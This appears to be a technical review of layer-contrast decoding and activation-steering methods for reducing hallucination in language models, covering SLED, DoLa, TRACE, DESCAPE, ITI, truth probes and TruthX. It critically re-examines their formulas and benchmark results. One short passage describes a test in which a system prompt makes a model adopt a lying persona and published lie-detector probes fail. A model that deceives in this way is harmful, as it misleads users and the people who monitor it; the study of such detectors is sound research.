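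A test on programming gave similarly mixed results. Nine models recommended software packages for tasks in Python and JavaScript, and the researchers checked whether the packages existed. SLED lowered the share of invented packages in nine of the eighteen cases, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one. The largest change was a drop from 23.0% to 19.0% for Llama in Python, and no other change exceeded 1.5 points.

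SLED sometimes barely changes an answer. One StrategyQA question asks whether Josh Blue, a comedian with cerebral palsy, can take part in the Paralympics. With greedy decoding, the model answered that he can't, because he is a comedian and the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities. With SLED, it gave the same argument and the same wrong answer, but left out the words "with disabilities". With DoLa, it mentioned that Blue has cerebral palsy but still answered incorrectly, on the grounds that he doesn't compete in sports.

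The re-run may have put SLED at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it candidate layers from only the lower or the upper part of each model, whereas Rashtchian and Juan describe a method that uses all the layers. The researchers also had a reason to want a weak baseline, just as SLED's developers had a reason to want a strong result.

The tuning mostly favoured SLED. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of λ and k for each model on GSM8K, the same benchmark they used for the reported results. For four models, they reported the highest of the six scores. The exception is DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for which they reported 69.0% with λ = 2, although λ = 1 had given 70.4%, the same as greedy decoding.

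The tuning runs also show how sensitive SLED is to λ. The table gives the GSM8K accuracy for the better of the two values of k, 10 and 20:

| Model | Greedy | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| GLM-4 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| Mistral | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Changing k hardly mattered. Raising λ from 2 to 3 lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral by 17 to 19 points. The flattening effect may explain this drop, because when λ is above 2, SLED can overturn the model's choice without any support from the early layers. A few such reversals would spoil the answer to a long calculation. Gemma 2 lost only about 2 points, however, so the damage also depends on the model.

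### Rising logits or early predictions?

The developers have explained SLED in two ways that sound alike but can imply opposite corrections. The 2024 derivation treats the change in a token's logit between earlier layers and the final layer as the useful information. Rashtchian and Juan instead write that SLED takes "a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers". Their example is the problem about discounted toys, where many intermediate layers predict the correct "x" instead of "=". On this account, SLED improves the output by using early layers that already predict the right token.

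The formula itself shows which description fits better. The sign of the cosine similarity depends on the dot product of its two vectors, which simplifies to

rᵢ − Σⱼ pₙⱼ rⱼ, where rᵢ = ℓ_Nᵢ − ℓₙᵢ

Here rᵢ is the rise in token i's logit from the early layer to the final one, and the sum is the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their early-layer probabilities. A token gets latent probability only if its logit rises more than this average, so the early layer's most probable token can get none while less probable tokens get some.

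The two accounts lead to different choices even in simple cases. The first row of the next table repeats the example of Victoria, whose logit rises late. In the second row, the logits for "x", "=" and a third token are 2.0, 1.0 and 0 at an early layer, and 2.0, 2.5 and 0 at the final layer. The last column is a plain average of the early and final distributions.

| Correct token | Greedy | DoLa | SLED, λ = 1 | Average of the two layers |
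|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, rises late | Vancouver | Victoria | Victoria | Vancouver |
| "x", favoured early | "=" | "=" | "=" | "x" |

In the second case, only the logit of "=" has risen, so SLED gives "=" all the latent probability. This increases its lead over "x" from 0.5 to about 1.3 and reinforces the model's mistake. The average picks "x", as Rashtchian and Juan's description would suggest.

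This problem doesn't depend on the invented numbers. If "x" is ahead of "=" at an intermediate layer but behind it at the final one, the logit of "=" must have risen relative to that of "x" between the two layers. So the change from any layer that predicts "x" to the final layer favours "=". A correction could come from layers where "x" was even further behind than at the final layer, because the change from those layers favours "x".

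The accounts overlap somewhat, because the cosine similarity also divides the dot product by the length of pₙ − eᵢ, which is shorter for tokens that the early layer considers likely. Suppose that an early layer gives "x" a probability of 0.40 and "=" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.50 thinly over thousands of tokens. The logits then rise by 10 for "x", by 11.5 for "=" and by 3 for the rest. The average rise, weighted by the early probabilities, is 6.65, so "x" is 3.35 above average and "=" is 4.85 above. Dividing by the lengths, 0.61 for "x" and 0.98 for "=", gives "x" the higher score, 5.5 to 4.9. Since "=" leads by only 0.11 at the final layer, SLED with λ at 2 would switch to "x". Early support can thus decide between two tokens whose logits both rise strongly and end up nearly equal.

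SLED does take a weighted average in its second phase, but it averages the latent distributions it has estimated from each layer's rise in logits, which can differ greatly from the early-exit distributions. For Victoria, the early-exit probability was 0.151 and the latent probability was 1. The rising-logit account also fits better with the finding that early layers predict the truth less well than the final layer, since averaging in worse predictions seems unlikely to improve the final layer's. *DeLTa* models the rise explicitly by fitting a straight line to each token's logits across the layers.

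If the rise matters, SLED needs early layers that distinguish between the candidates. When an early layer gives every token the same logit, the rise is largest for the token the final layer ranks first, so the comparison adds no information. With λ at 2 or less, SLED then makes the same choice as greedy decoding. Yu and colleagues found almost uniform early predictions when they ran DoLa on Llama 3.1 8B, although their software may have caused part of this. Similar predictions in SLED could explain why it barely changed that model's short answers in the re-run, but not why the long answers lost correct claims. At least some of the layers must therefore have produced a different ranking.

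## Later methods that read the layers differently

DoLa subtracts an early prediction at every token, taking it from the candidate layer that differs most from the final one. Later methods change one or more of these choices. Some pick the layer by another rule, some subtract only at certain tokens or subtract something other than an early prediction, and some don't subtract at all. Most of the results come from each method's own developers.

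### Which layer to subtract

DoLa's choice of layer depends on the final layer, which is a weakness if the final layer is wrong. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, instead use the entropy of each early-exit distribution, subtracting the lowest-entropy layer for TruthfulQA and the highest-entropy layer for other tests. They also estimate what the final prediction would be with a few more layers, usually five. If a leading token's probability rises or falls steadily over about the last ten layers, they fit a straight line to it and extend the line.

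The tests covered only the four original LLaMA base models. On TruthfulQA, the method's MC1 score was 36.1% for the 7B model, compared with 32.2% for DoLa, but it was slightly below DoLa's for the 33B model. On FACTOR's Wikipedia set, the advantage over DoLa was less than a point at every size. Most of the improvement seems to come from extending the lines. Adding that step to DoLa raised the 7B model's MC1 to 34.3%, while the entropy rule alone reached 32.7% and lowered MC3 from 32.1% to 30.2%. The highest-entropy rule is also odd, since subtracting a flat distribution changes little.

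Sakai and colleagues choose the layer by how its attention is spread over the earlier tokens. One rule takes the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. The other two take the layer with the most concentrated or the most widely spread attention. Everything else works as in DoLa. Each cell below gives MC1 and MC3 on TruthfulQA for four of the ten models:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Most concentrated attention |
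|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.3 / 20.6 | 34.6 / 30.5 | 33.4 / 36.5 |
| Phi-2 | 28.5 / 21.9 | 33.4 / 30.3 | 29.3 / 34.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.8 / 25.6 | 35.1 / 29.9 | 35.0 / 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 / 26.3 | 35.6 / 30.6 | 35.5 / 30.5 |

For LLaMA 7B and Phi-2, the attention rule improved MC3 but lowered MC1. For LLaMA 7B, it mostly chose layers 22 to 30, whereas DoLa chose layer 16 more than 80% of the time. Chuang and colleagues had already found that always subtracting layer 30 beat DoLa on this model, so the improvement in MC3 may come simply from using later layers.

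For Mistral and Llama 3.1, DoLa and all three attention rules scored within 0.2 points of each other and about four points above ordinary decoding. The choice of which layer to subtract may therefore matter little, and the gain may come from something all four versions share, such as the plausibility constraint. But on FACTOR's news set, the contrast lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 67.7% with ordinary decoding to between 44.0% and 52.7%, depending on the version.

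Neither of these methods trains anything, but both use labelled benchmark questions to choose the range of candidate layers.

### When to contrast, and with what

DoLa contrasts layers even when the next word is obvious or the model only has to copy something from the question. Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding (ActLCD), from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains a small network to switch the contrast on or off at each token. Each token in the training text has a label for whether to contrast there. The network first learns to imitate these labels, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it to maximise a reward over the whole answer. The reward is 1 for a correct contrast, 2 for correctly leaving a token alone, −1 for an unnecessary contrast and −5 for a missed one. The larger penalty for missed contrasts favours contrasting when the network is uncertain.

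In the developers' tests on five models, ActLCD beat greedy decoding by 0.4 to 7.5 points on StrategyQA and by 0.5 to 7.2 on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the product of the truthful and informative percentages rose by 1.3 to 19.8 points. A simpler switch that contrasted layers only when the model was confident did much worse. With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, it scored 61% to 67%, depending on the threshold, compared with 67.8% for greedy decoding and 75.3% for ActLCD. The learned switch adds 3% to 5% to DoLa's time per token, but unlike DoLa, it needs labelled training data.

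*LayerCake* distinguishes between types of token in the input. In Llama 2 7B, the first five layers attend mostly to punctuation and to the marker that opens every input, and layers 5 to 16 increasingly attend to words that carry meaning. LayerCake blocks attention to punctuation in the early layers and to meaningful words in the middle ones. It then contrasts the normal prediction with the disturbed one:

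score(x) = (1 + α) log p(x) − log p_disturbed(x)

This is the ICD formula with w = 1 + α, but the weaker model needs no training. When asked for Japan's most popular sport, the disturbed model answered "Sumo" instead of "Baseball". Subtracting such errors helps only if the normal model tends toward them too. LayerCake reports gains on several benchmarks with Llama 2 and Llama 3. It chose where to intervene by measuring how much blocking each token type lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Accuracy on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence of which attention the model uses for facts.

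PruneCD also replaces the early exit, because Yu and colleagues found that DoLa's early predictions for Llama 3.1 8B were almost uniform. It removes some layers and lets the remaining ones, including the last, finish the computation. The last layers usually turn a vague prediction into a definite one, so the shortened model should produce a distribution that is worse than the full model's but still informative. However, the layers after a gap have to run twice, once in the full model and once in the shortened one.

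### Adjusting scores without a contrast

Some methods use the layers to adjust each token's score directly. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* introduces END, which measures how a single token's probability is distributed across layers. In the invented DoLa example about Washington State, Seattle's probabilities at the three layers were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, and Olympia's were 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35. Dividing each probability by its city's total gives a distribution across layers, with an entropy of 1.10 for Seattle and 0.90 for Olympia. Olympia's entropy is lower because its probability rises more sharply. END treats such a rise as a sign of factual knowledge and raises the token's score.

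DeLTa fits a straight line to each token's logits across layers and extends it to predict later values. In the SLED example, Victoria's logit rose from 0.4 to 1.6 while Vancouver's stayed at 2.0. Extending both lines by a third of the distance between the two layers would make the logits equal, and going further would put Victoria ahead. Das and colleagues use a similar method but subtract an early layer afterwards. Extending the line can't distinguish a correct answer that is rising too slowly from a wrong one that is rising for other reasons.

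*In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced Activation Decoding, which compares hidden states across positions in the context instead of across layers. It measures how strongly the hidden state at each earlier position activates a candidate token. The scoring favors candidates that a few positions activate strongly over candidates that many positions activate weakly.

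None of these three methods changes or trains the answering model.

### TRACE

TRACE tries to choose the right kind of correction for each question. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, describes cases where the true answer leads through most of the layers and loses only at the end, and others where several answers compete throughout. A method that always trusts early layers, or always subtracts them, will get some of these wrong. TRACE therefore has three corrections and uses the layers' scores and the model's weights to choose between them. It can only rank answers that someone supplies, so it isn't yet a way of writing them. (TRACE-LD, despite its name, is an unrelated adapter.)

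It works in five steps:

1. Run the model on the question followed by each candidate answer. At every layer, apply the output head and average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The final layer's averages, b, are the ordinary scores.
2. Take the upper half of the layers, leaving out the final one, and subtract each layer's mean score to give a matrix X. Compute d = (Σμⱼ)² / Σμⱼ², where μⱼ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. This counts the independent patterns of preference. If every layer has the same pattern, whether stronger, weaker or reversed, d is 1. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 would give 1.22.
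3. If d is above 1.0015, find the most decisive layer, which has a wide gap between its top two answers and low entropy. Choose that layer's favourite only if the final layer is uncertain and some layer in the upper half has a gap at least 2.7 times as wide as the final layer's. Otherwise keep the ordinary answer.
4. If d is 1.0015 or less, calculate a ratio from the model's weights, I(M). If it is above 1, compute a second set of scores, t, by blending the final logits with logits from several depths. Rank the answers by (1 − λ)b + λt, where λ is 1, −1 or 0.
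5. If I(M) is 1 or less, keep the ordinary answer unless its average log-probability is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. In that case, rank the answers by their scores at layer 0.

In step 4, λ is 0 unless the gap between the top two answers is wider in t than in b. When the gap is wider and the blend raises the score of the ordinary top answer, λ is 1 and t replaces b. If the blend instead lowers that score, λ is −1 and the result is 2b − t, which subtracts the blended scores much as DoLa subtracts those of an early layer.

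Ranade tested TRACE on 15 models, from the original LLaMA to Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. Besides TruthfulQA, the tests were two parts of HaluEval, in which the model has to prefer a correct answer or summary to a hallucinated one. With the same settings throughout, MC1 and MC2 rose in all 45 combinations of model and test. The average MC1 gain was 12.3 points, but it varied considerably between tests:

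| Test | Ordinary MC1, average | TRACE MC1, average | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.8 | 36.5 | 1.7 to 13.3 |
| HaluEval answers | 65.5 | 78.5 | 1.0 to 43.6 |
| HaluEval summaries | 36.7 | 53.7 | 2.0 to 47.2 |

The number of candidates largely determines which correction TRACE uses. With two candidates, d is always 1, so every HaluEval question goes to step 4 or 5, compared with about 5% of TruthfulQA questions.

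The largest gains are on tests where ordinary scoring was below the 50% expected by chance. With ordinary scoring, Gemma 3 1B chose the correct summary only 30.2% of the time. Reversing every choice would have given 69.8%, which accounts for most of the rise to 77.4% with TRACE. The three Gemma models on the two HaluEval tests make up 6 of the 45 model-test combinations but contribute 39% of the total MC1 gain. Even with TRACE, five models stayed below 50% on summaries.

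The formula for λ can reject an answer that ranks first on both sets of scores. For example, suppose two answers have ordinary scores of −1.0 and −1.2 and blended scores of −2.0 and −3.0. Blending widens the gap between them and lowers the first answer's score, so λ is −1. The final scores are 0 and 0.6, and TRACE picks the second answer. This rule helps when a model's top-ranked answer is usually wrong, as with Gemma on summaries, but it doesn't recover evidence for the second answer from the layers.

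The layer-0 scores are even harder to interpret as knowledge, because they come from the embedding of the current token alone. Das and colleagues describe such predictions as close to a bigram distribution, which depends only on the preceding token. On HaluEval, the six models with a low I(M) can change their answers only by using these scores, yet they gained 2 to 14 points on answers and 2 to 30 on summaries. Those gains must come from how the options are worded, a known weakness of HaluEval.

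The TruthfulQA gains are smaller but don't depend on reversing a below-chance score or on layer 0. They may still depend partly on wording. One question is about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. The true answer is a full sentence denying any link between the zodiac and personality, and the false ones are traits such as "cunning". All 15 models chose a false answer with ordinary scoring, and TRACE corrected 12 of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, the decisive layer was layer 3 of 80, and the model is unlikely to have retrieved a fact about astrology by then. In another example, the true answer led at every layer from 0 to 39, including the embedding.

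Ranade also proves that mixing two sets of scores can't produce every possible winner. If b is (3, 2, 1) and t is (2, 3, 1), no value of λ puts the third answer first, but another layer with scores of (1, 1, 5) does. This justifies a separate correction for questions with several answers, but it doesn't show that the answers the correction adds are more likely to be true.

TRACE needs no training or labels when it runs, and Ranade used the same settings for every model. But Ranade tested sensitivity to those settings on the same 45 combinations as the main results. The blend in step 4 reads the model at 26.92%, 57.69% and 84.61% of its depth, which correspond to layers 7, 15 and 22 of a 26-layer model. Gemma 3 1B, which showed the largest gain, has 26 layers, so it may have influenced the choice of settings. Ranade compares TRACE only with ordinary scoring, not with DoLa or SLED. TRACE takes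 2.27 times as long as ordinary scoring on average.

### DESCAPE

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents DESCAPE, a method that aims to stop a false answer before the model generates its first wrong word. DESCAPE estimates how much each candidate token depends on a particular group of layers, and penalises tokens that depend too heavily on those layers.

To find those layers, they gave the model TriviaQA questions that it could answer and switched off part of it. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, called the MLP, which processes each position separately. They set the MLP outputs to zero in seven consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The drop was largest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B. All three models were instruction-tuned.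 For any candidate token v, the signal is then

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_ablated(v)

where p_ablated is the prediction with those MLPs switched off. The signal was high for names, numbers and answers, and near zero for words like "the". Within false TruthfulQA answers, it was more often unusually high for the hallucinated tokens than for the rest.

Calculating δ exactly requires a second run of the model at every token, so Ryu and colleagues train a small network to estimate it from the hidden state and the candidate's embedding. The training uses 1,000 to 3,000 general prompts, with the measured δ as the target. No one has to label statements as true or false for this step, although finding the layers in the first place requires questions with known answers. DESCAPE then adjusts each candidate's score in a beam search that keeps five partial answers:

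score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 · max(0, δ(v) − 3) + 0.3 · [0.5 ≤ δ(v) < 3]

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One test question asks which Northern European country has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. Greedy decoding answered Finland, and DESCAPE correctly answered Estonia. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Finland has a log-probability of −0.5 and a δ of 6, and Estonia has a log-probability of −1.4 and a δ of 2. Finland's score falls to −2.0 and Estonia's rises to −1.1.

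The signal has the same form as the contrast in DeCoRe, which subtracts a version of the model without its retrieval heads. But DeCoRe favours tokens with a large difference, whereas DESCAPE penalises them. The two methods would contradict each other if they measured the same difference, but they switch off different parts of the model. Ryu and colleagues' measurements also raise a problem for the penalty. In correct answers, the signal for factual tokens was on average 9.9 higher than for function words, which puts a typical correct name far above the threshold of 3. The penalty therefore applies to correct names as well as incorrect ones, and it helps only if the incorrect ones have an even higher δ.

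The most informative comparison is with ordinary beam search, since DESCAPE uses beam search too. Each cell gives the scores for greedy decoding, beam search and DESCAPE, in that order:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 44.4 / 44.9 / 48.5 | 41.6 / 42.6 / 43.4 | 39.7 / 41.5 / 42.2 |
| FreshQA, lenient grading | 33.0 / 33.8 / 33.2 | 33.3 / 32.8 / 34.8 | 29.8 / 33.7 / 31.3 |
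| FActScore biographies | 47.1 / 44.9 / 67.2 | 47.0 / 48.2 / 47.9 | 40.7 / 41.4 / 40.8 |
| Natural Questions, word overlap | 25.2 / 24.4 / 23.4 | 14.9 / 13.7 / 15.7 | 22.9 / 20.4 / 21.3 |
| TriviaQA, word overlap | 54.6 / 58.5 / 55.6 | 54.4 / 58.4 / 58.8 | 56.0 / 56.6 / 57.3 |

DESCAPE beats beam search by 22 points on Llama's biographies, but its other results range from 2.9 points below beam search to 3.6 points above it. The signal probably explains only a small part of the 22-point gain. In a pilot test on 100 samples, the same decoder scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus off and 61.6 with both on.

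In the pilot tests, two runs with identical settings scored 52.8 and 48.2 on 100 TruthfulQA questions. That difference is larger than DESCAPE's gain over beam search on the full set for any of the three models. The estimated signal worked slightly better than the exact one on TruthfulQA in all three models, although it put only 56% to 69% of candidates in the same category (low, moderate or high δ) as the exact signal did. This suggests that the gains don't depend much on measuring δ accurately.

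Ryu and colleagues attribute the weak results on short questions partly to longer answers. Llama's answers were about four times as long with DESCAPE as with greedy decoding. One possible cause is that the penalty doesn't apply to function words, so starting a sentence is penalized less than giving a name straight away. To allow for length, they also counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. On this measure, Llama's TriviaQA score rose from 41.9% to 49.6%, but a longer answer has more chances to include the right words.

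These figures also seem to contain an error. Greedy decoding with Qwen scores 48.1% on TriviaQA by exact match but only 25.4% on the more lenient measure, even though every exact match contains the reference answer and should count under both. The columns for TriviaQA and Natural Questions may have been swapped.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the decoding method in many cases. Telling the model to answer "with only the entity or short phrase" raised DESCAPE's exact-match scores by 5.5 to 21 points. DESCAPE takes only 1.10 times as long per token as greedy decoding because it stops searching once a finished answer outscores the unfinished ones.

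Ryu and colleagues also tested ActLCD and END with their default settings, and neither did as well as its developers had reported. ActLCD raised Mistral's combined TruthfulQA score by only 1.5 points, compared with 19.8 in the developers' test of the same model, though the two tests used different prompts. END lengthened Llama's answers on Natural Questions from 12 tokens to 121 and cut Mistral's FActScore from 47.0 to 21.6. It did little harm to Qwen and raised its TruthfulQA score from 39.7 to 42.1, so the default settings may not suit Llama and Mistral.

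## Inference-time intervention: shifting activations toward truthful answers

DoLa and SLED correct the logits after the model has computed them, whereas inference-time intervention (ITI) changes the model's activations while it is still processing each token. ITI adds a fixed vector to the output of each of a few dozen attention heads, and the later layers turn the altered hidden state into logits. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) chose these vectors by comparing the model's activations on true and false answers.

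Researchers usually group ITI with decoding methods because it changes the next-token distribution without changing the trained weights. However, it is also close to model editing. Each vector it adds is the same for every token and question, so a developer could add the vectors to the model's bias terms once and get an edited model that behaves identically. ITI also needs labelled answers to find its vectors, whereas DoLa and SLED need them only to choose settings.

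### From a probe to a shift

Li, Patel and colleagues developed inference-time intervention (ITI) after finding that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA often wrote false answers to TruthfulQA questions, even though a linear probe on a single attention head could separate true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. They put the difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy at about 40 percentage points, and took it as a sign that the model's activations contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

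Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of the model's written answers overstates how much information about truth the model's activations contain. TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question, so a probe that always predicted "false" would be right about 56% of the time. Written answers have no such baseline, so some gap would remain even if the model used all the information in its activations.

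The method has five steps:

1. Give the model each question with one of its reference answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. This LLaMA model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers.
2. Train a separate logistic regression probe on each head to predict whether the answer is true.
3. Keep the heads whose probes are most accurate on answers held back from training. Li, Patel and colleagues kept 48.
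4. In each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average output for true ones. This gives a direction θ, scaled to length 1. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
5. When the model answers a new question, add a shift along θ to each chosen head's output at every token.

Leaving out the feed-forward part of the layer, the hidden state after layer n becomes

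hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Σⱼ Wₙⱼ (oₙⱼ + α σₙⱼ θₙⱼ)

Here oₙⱼ is the output of head j, Wₙⱼ is the matrix that adds it to the hidden state, and α is the strength of the intervention. The shift is zero for heads outside the chosen 48.

Li, Patel and colleagues set α to 15, so each chosen head's output shifts by 15 standard deviations along θ. In an invented example, a head's outputs along θ average 0.3 for true answers and 0.1 for false ones, with a σ of 0.2. The shift is then 3.0, which puts every output far outside the range the probe was trained on. The probe's accuracy was measured on ordinary outputs, so it is weak evidence of how later layers will respond to such extreme ones.

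### Results on TruthfulQA and beyond

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, though later papers often call it truthfulness. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness shows that the informative share fell only from about 99% to 98%, so refusals can explain very little of the gain.

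At higher strengths, however, the model increasingly answers "I have no comment", and the combined score falls again. The useful range of α therefore has to be found by trial. It may also differ between models. Sun tried four strengths on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and the best one scored two points below greedy decoding.

Li, Patel and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, without refitting them, to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. Scores rose on all three, but by about five points or less, compared with more than 30 points for Alpaca on TruthfulQA. On these three benchmarks, the model ranked supplied answers instead of writing its own.

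### Truth or the style of TruthfulQA?

A probe that separates true from false answers may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data. For example, many true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, so the probes may detect denial or caution. If so, ITI would make the model deny or hedge more often without helping it recall facts such as the capital of British Columbia.

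Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this directly. They trained probes on TruthfulQA using attention-head outputs from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then applied them to eight other datasets. They also simply asked the model whether each answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50:

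| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Difference between averages | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The second row is the most relevant to ITI, because ITI takes its directions from the difference between averages. Outside TruthfulQA, that direction was hardly better than chance. But the test was hard, because five of the eight datasets involved summaries or the completion of stories and everyday scenes, where a wrong option isn't always a false statement about the world.

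The same researchers then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on types of task not included in the training. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. This suggests that the model has a fairly general signal of correctness, but that training probes on TruthfulQA alone is a poor way to find it.

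### Do truth directions generalise?

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this middle position. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) offers one of the better arguments that probes detect more than wording. It re-examined well-known probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on datasets of simple true and false statements. A classifier given only the words of the statements did little better than chance on most of these datasets. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish-English translation, compared with 49% for the word-only classifier.

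Probes transferred poorly between other pairs of datasets. Those trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones were 7% accurate for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate for a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe labeled almost all the true statements false and the false ones true.

Negation causes similar reversals in some layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4, the probes separated true from false statements of this kind almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near zero. The probes worked on both kinds of statement only from the middle layers onward.

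Poulis and colleagues explain that the early layers mainly represent a mixture of truth and sentence polarity (whether the statement contains a "not"). ITI selects heads by probe accuracy, which wouldn't reveal this problem unless the training answers balanced truth and polarity. The middle-layer probes were also much less reliable when judging a statement required counting or arithmetic.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M. R. Bhandari and colleagues (2026) followed each of a model's own answers with the word "True" or "False" and trained a probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not use an answer's length or style as a shortcut.

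They trained small neural networks in this way on TriviaQA alone, for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. The networks beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. So there is still a modest signal of correctness when style can't help. The difference between averages did worse than the neural network in five of the six cases, which suggests that a single direction of the kind ITI uses misses part of that signal.

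A probe meant to detect truth can also end up detecting whether an answer follows the model's instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a system prompt that makes the model adopt a persona who states falsehoods, so the false answer is both more likely and the one that follows instructions. Several published probes that had done well elsewhere scored below chance in this setting. New probes, trained on data that separated truth from likelihood and instruction-following, did much better.

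Better training data for probes can't solve everything, because the model's representation of truth is fragile. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered text. Even with the new probes, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew less familiar to the model, on TruthfulQA and three other datasets. This may be less of a problem in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in such models, where probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and short question answering.

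### What the shift changes

Even a probe that detects truth perfectly might point to a direction that the model doesn't use when it writes. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the ITI experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. The result at first favoured ITI's reasoning, because shifting the heads with the most accurate probes clearly improved the combined TruthfulQA score, whereas shifting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

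Wang and Veitch then replaced ITI's shift with one optimised to make the true reference answers more likely and the false ones less likely. With this stronger edit, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the larger sets, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

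ITI's success therefore doesn't show that the model stores or controls truthfulness in the chosen heads. The single-head result also suggests that TruthfulQA may reward sceptical answers. Editing one head out of 1,024 is unlikely to restore hundreds of unrelated facts, but it could plausibly make the model's answers more sceptical.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested steering on questions unrelated to misconceptions. They first showed that a model can have both a general truth direction and directions specific to one domain, such as empirical facts or fiction. They then added these directions, one at a time, to layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified.

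The domain-specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. In the invented example, Victoria needed a gain of more than 0.5 to overtake Vancouver. The effect was also largest where the correct answer was already far ahead and close to zero where the wrong answer was ahead, so steering mostly increased the lead of correct answers that the model would have given anyway.

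This intervention was weaker than ITI, acting on one layer instead of 48 heads, so a stronger one might have changed more answers. But it is the most direct test of whether truth directions bring out latent knowledge, and it showed almost no sign that they do. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model even if they don't help to steer it.

### TruthX and other successors

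Several later methods try to improve on ITI's shift along a single fixed direction. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains several probes at right angles to one another so that they can capture more than one aspect of truth. The paper reports an increase from 40.8% to 74.5% on TruthfulQA for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Shifting a model's activations to make its answers more truthful may also change their meaning or style. To avoid this, *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) trains an auto-encoder, a network that compresses the model's internal representations and then reconstructs them, with two separate compressed spaces. One is meant to hold the meaning of the text and the other its truthfulness. TruthX uses contrastive learning, which pulls similar examples together and pushes different ones apart, to find the direction from untruthful to truthful in the second space.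 During generation, it edits only the truthfulness space.

According to the *TruthX* code repository, the method improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20% across 13 models. Editing in the opposite direction made the models hallucinate, so the direction does affect their answers. But a direction that captured scepticism could have both effects on TruthfulQA, and TruthX's separation of truthfulness from meaning doesn't rule this out.

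Other successors vary the correction from case to case. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adjusts its strength, pointing out that applying the same strength to all answers, as ITI does, may spoil correct ones. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a model to produce a separate correction vector for each question, and reports that this also works in domains the model wasn't trained on. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the activations and picks the direction that matches the input. Its main benchmark is still TruthfulQA, and it fits its directions on part of that dataset, so the question of style remains open for IDEEA too.

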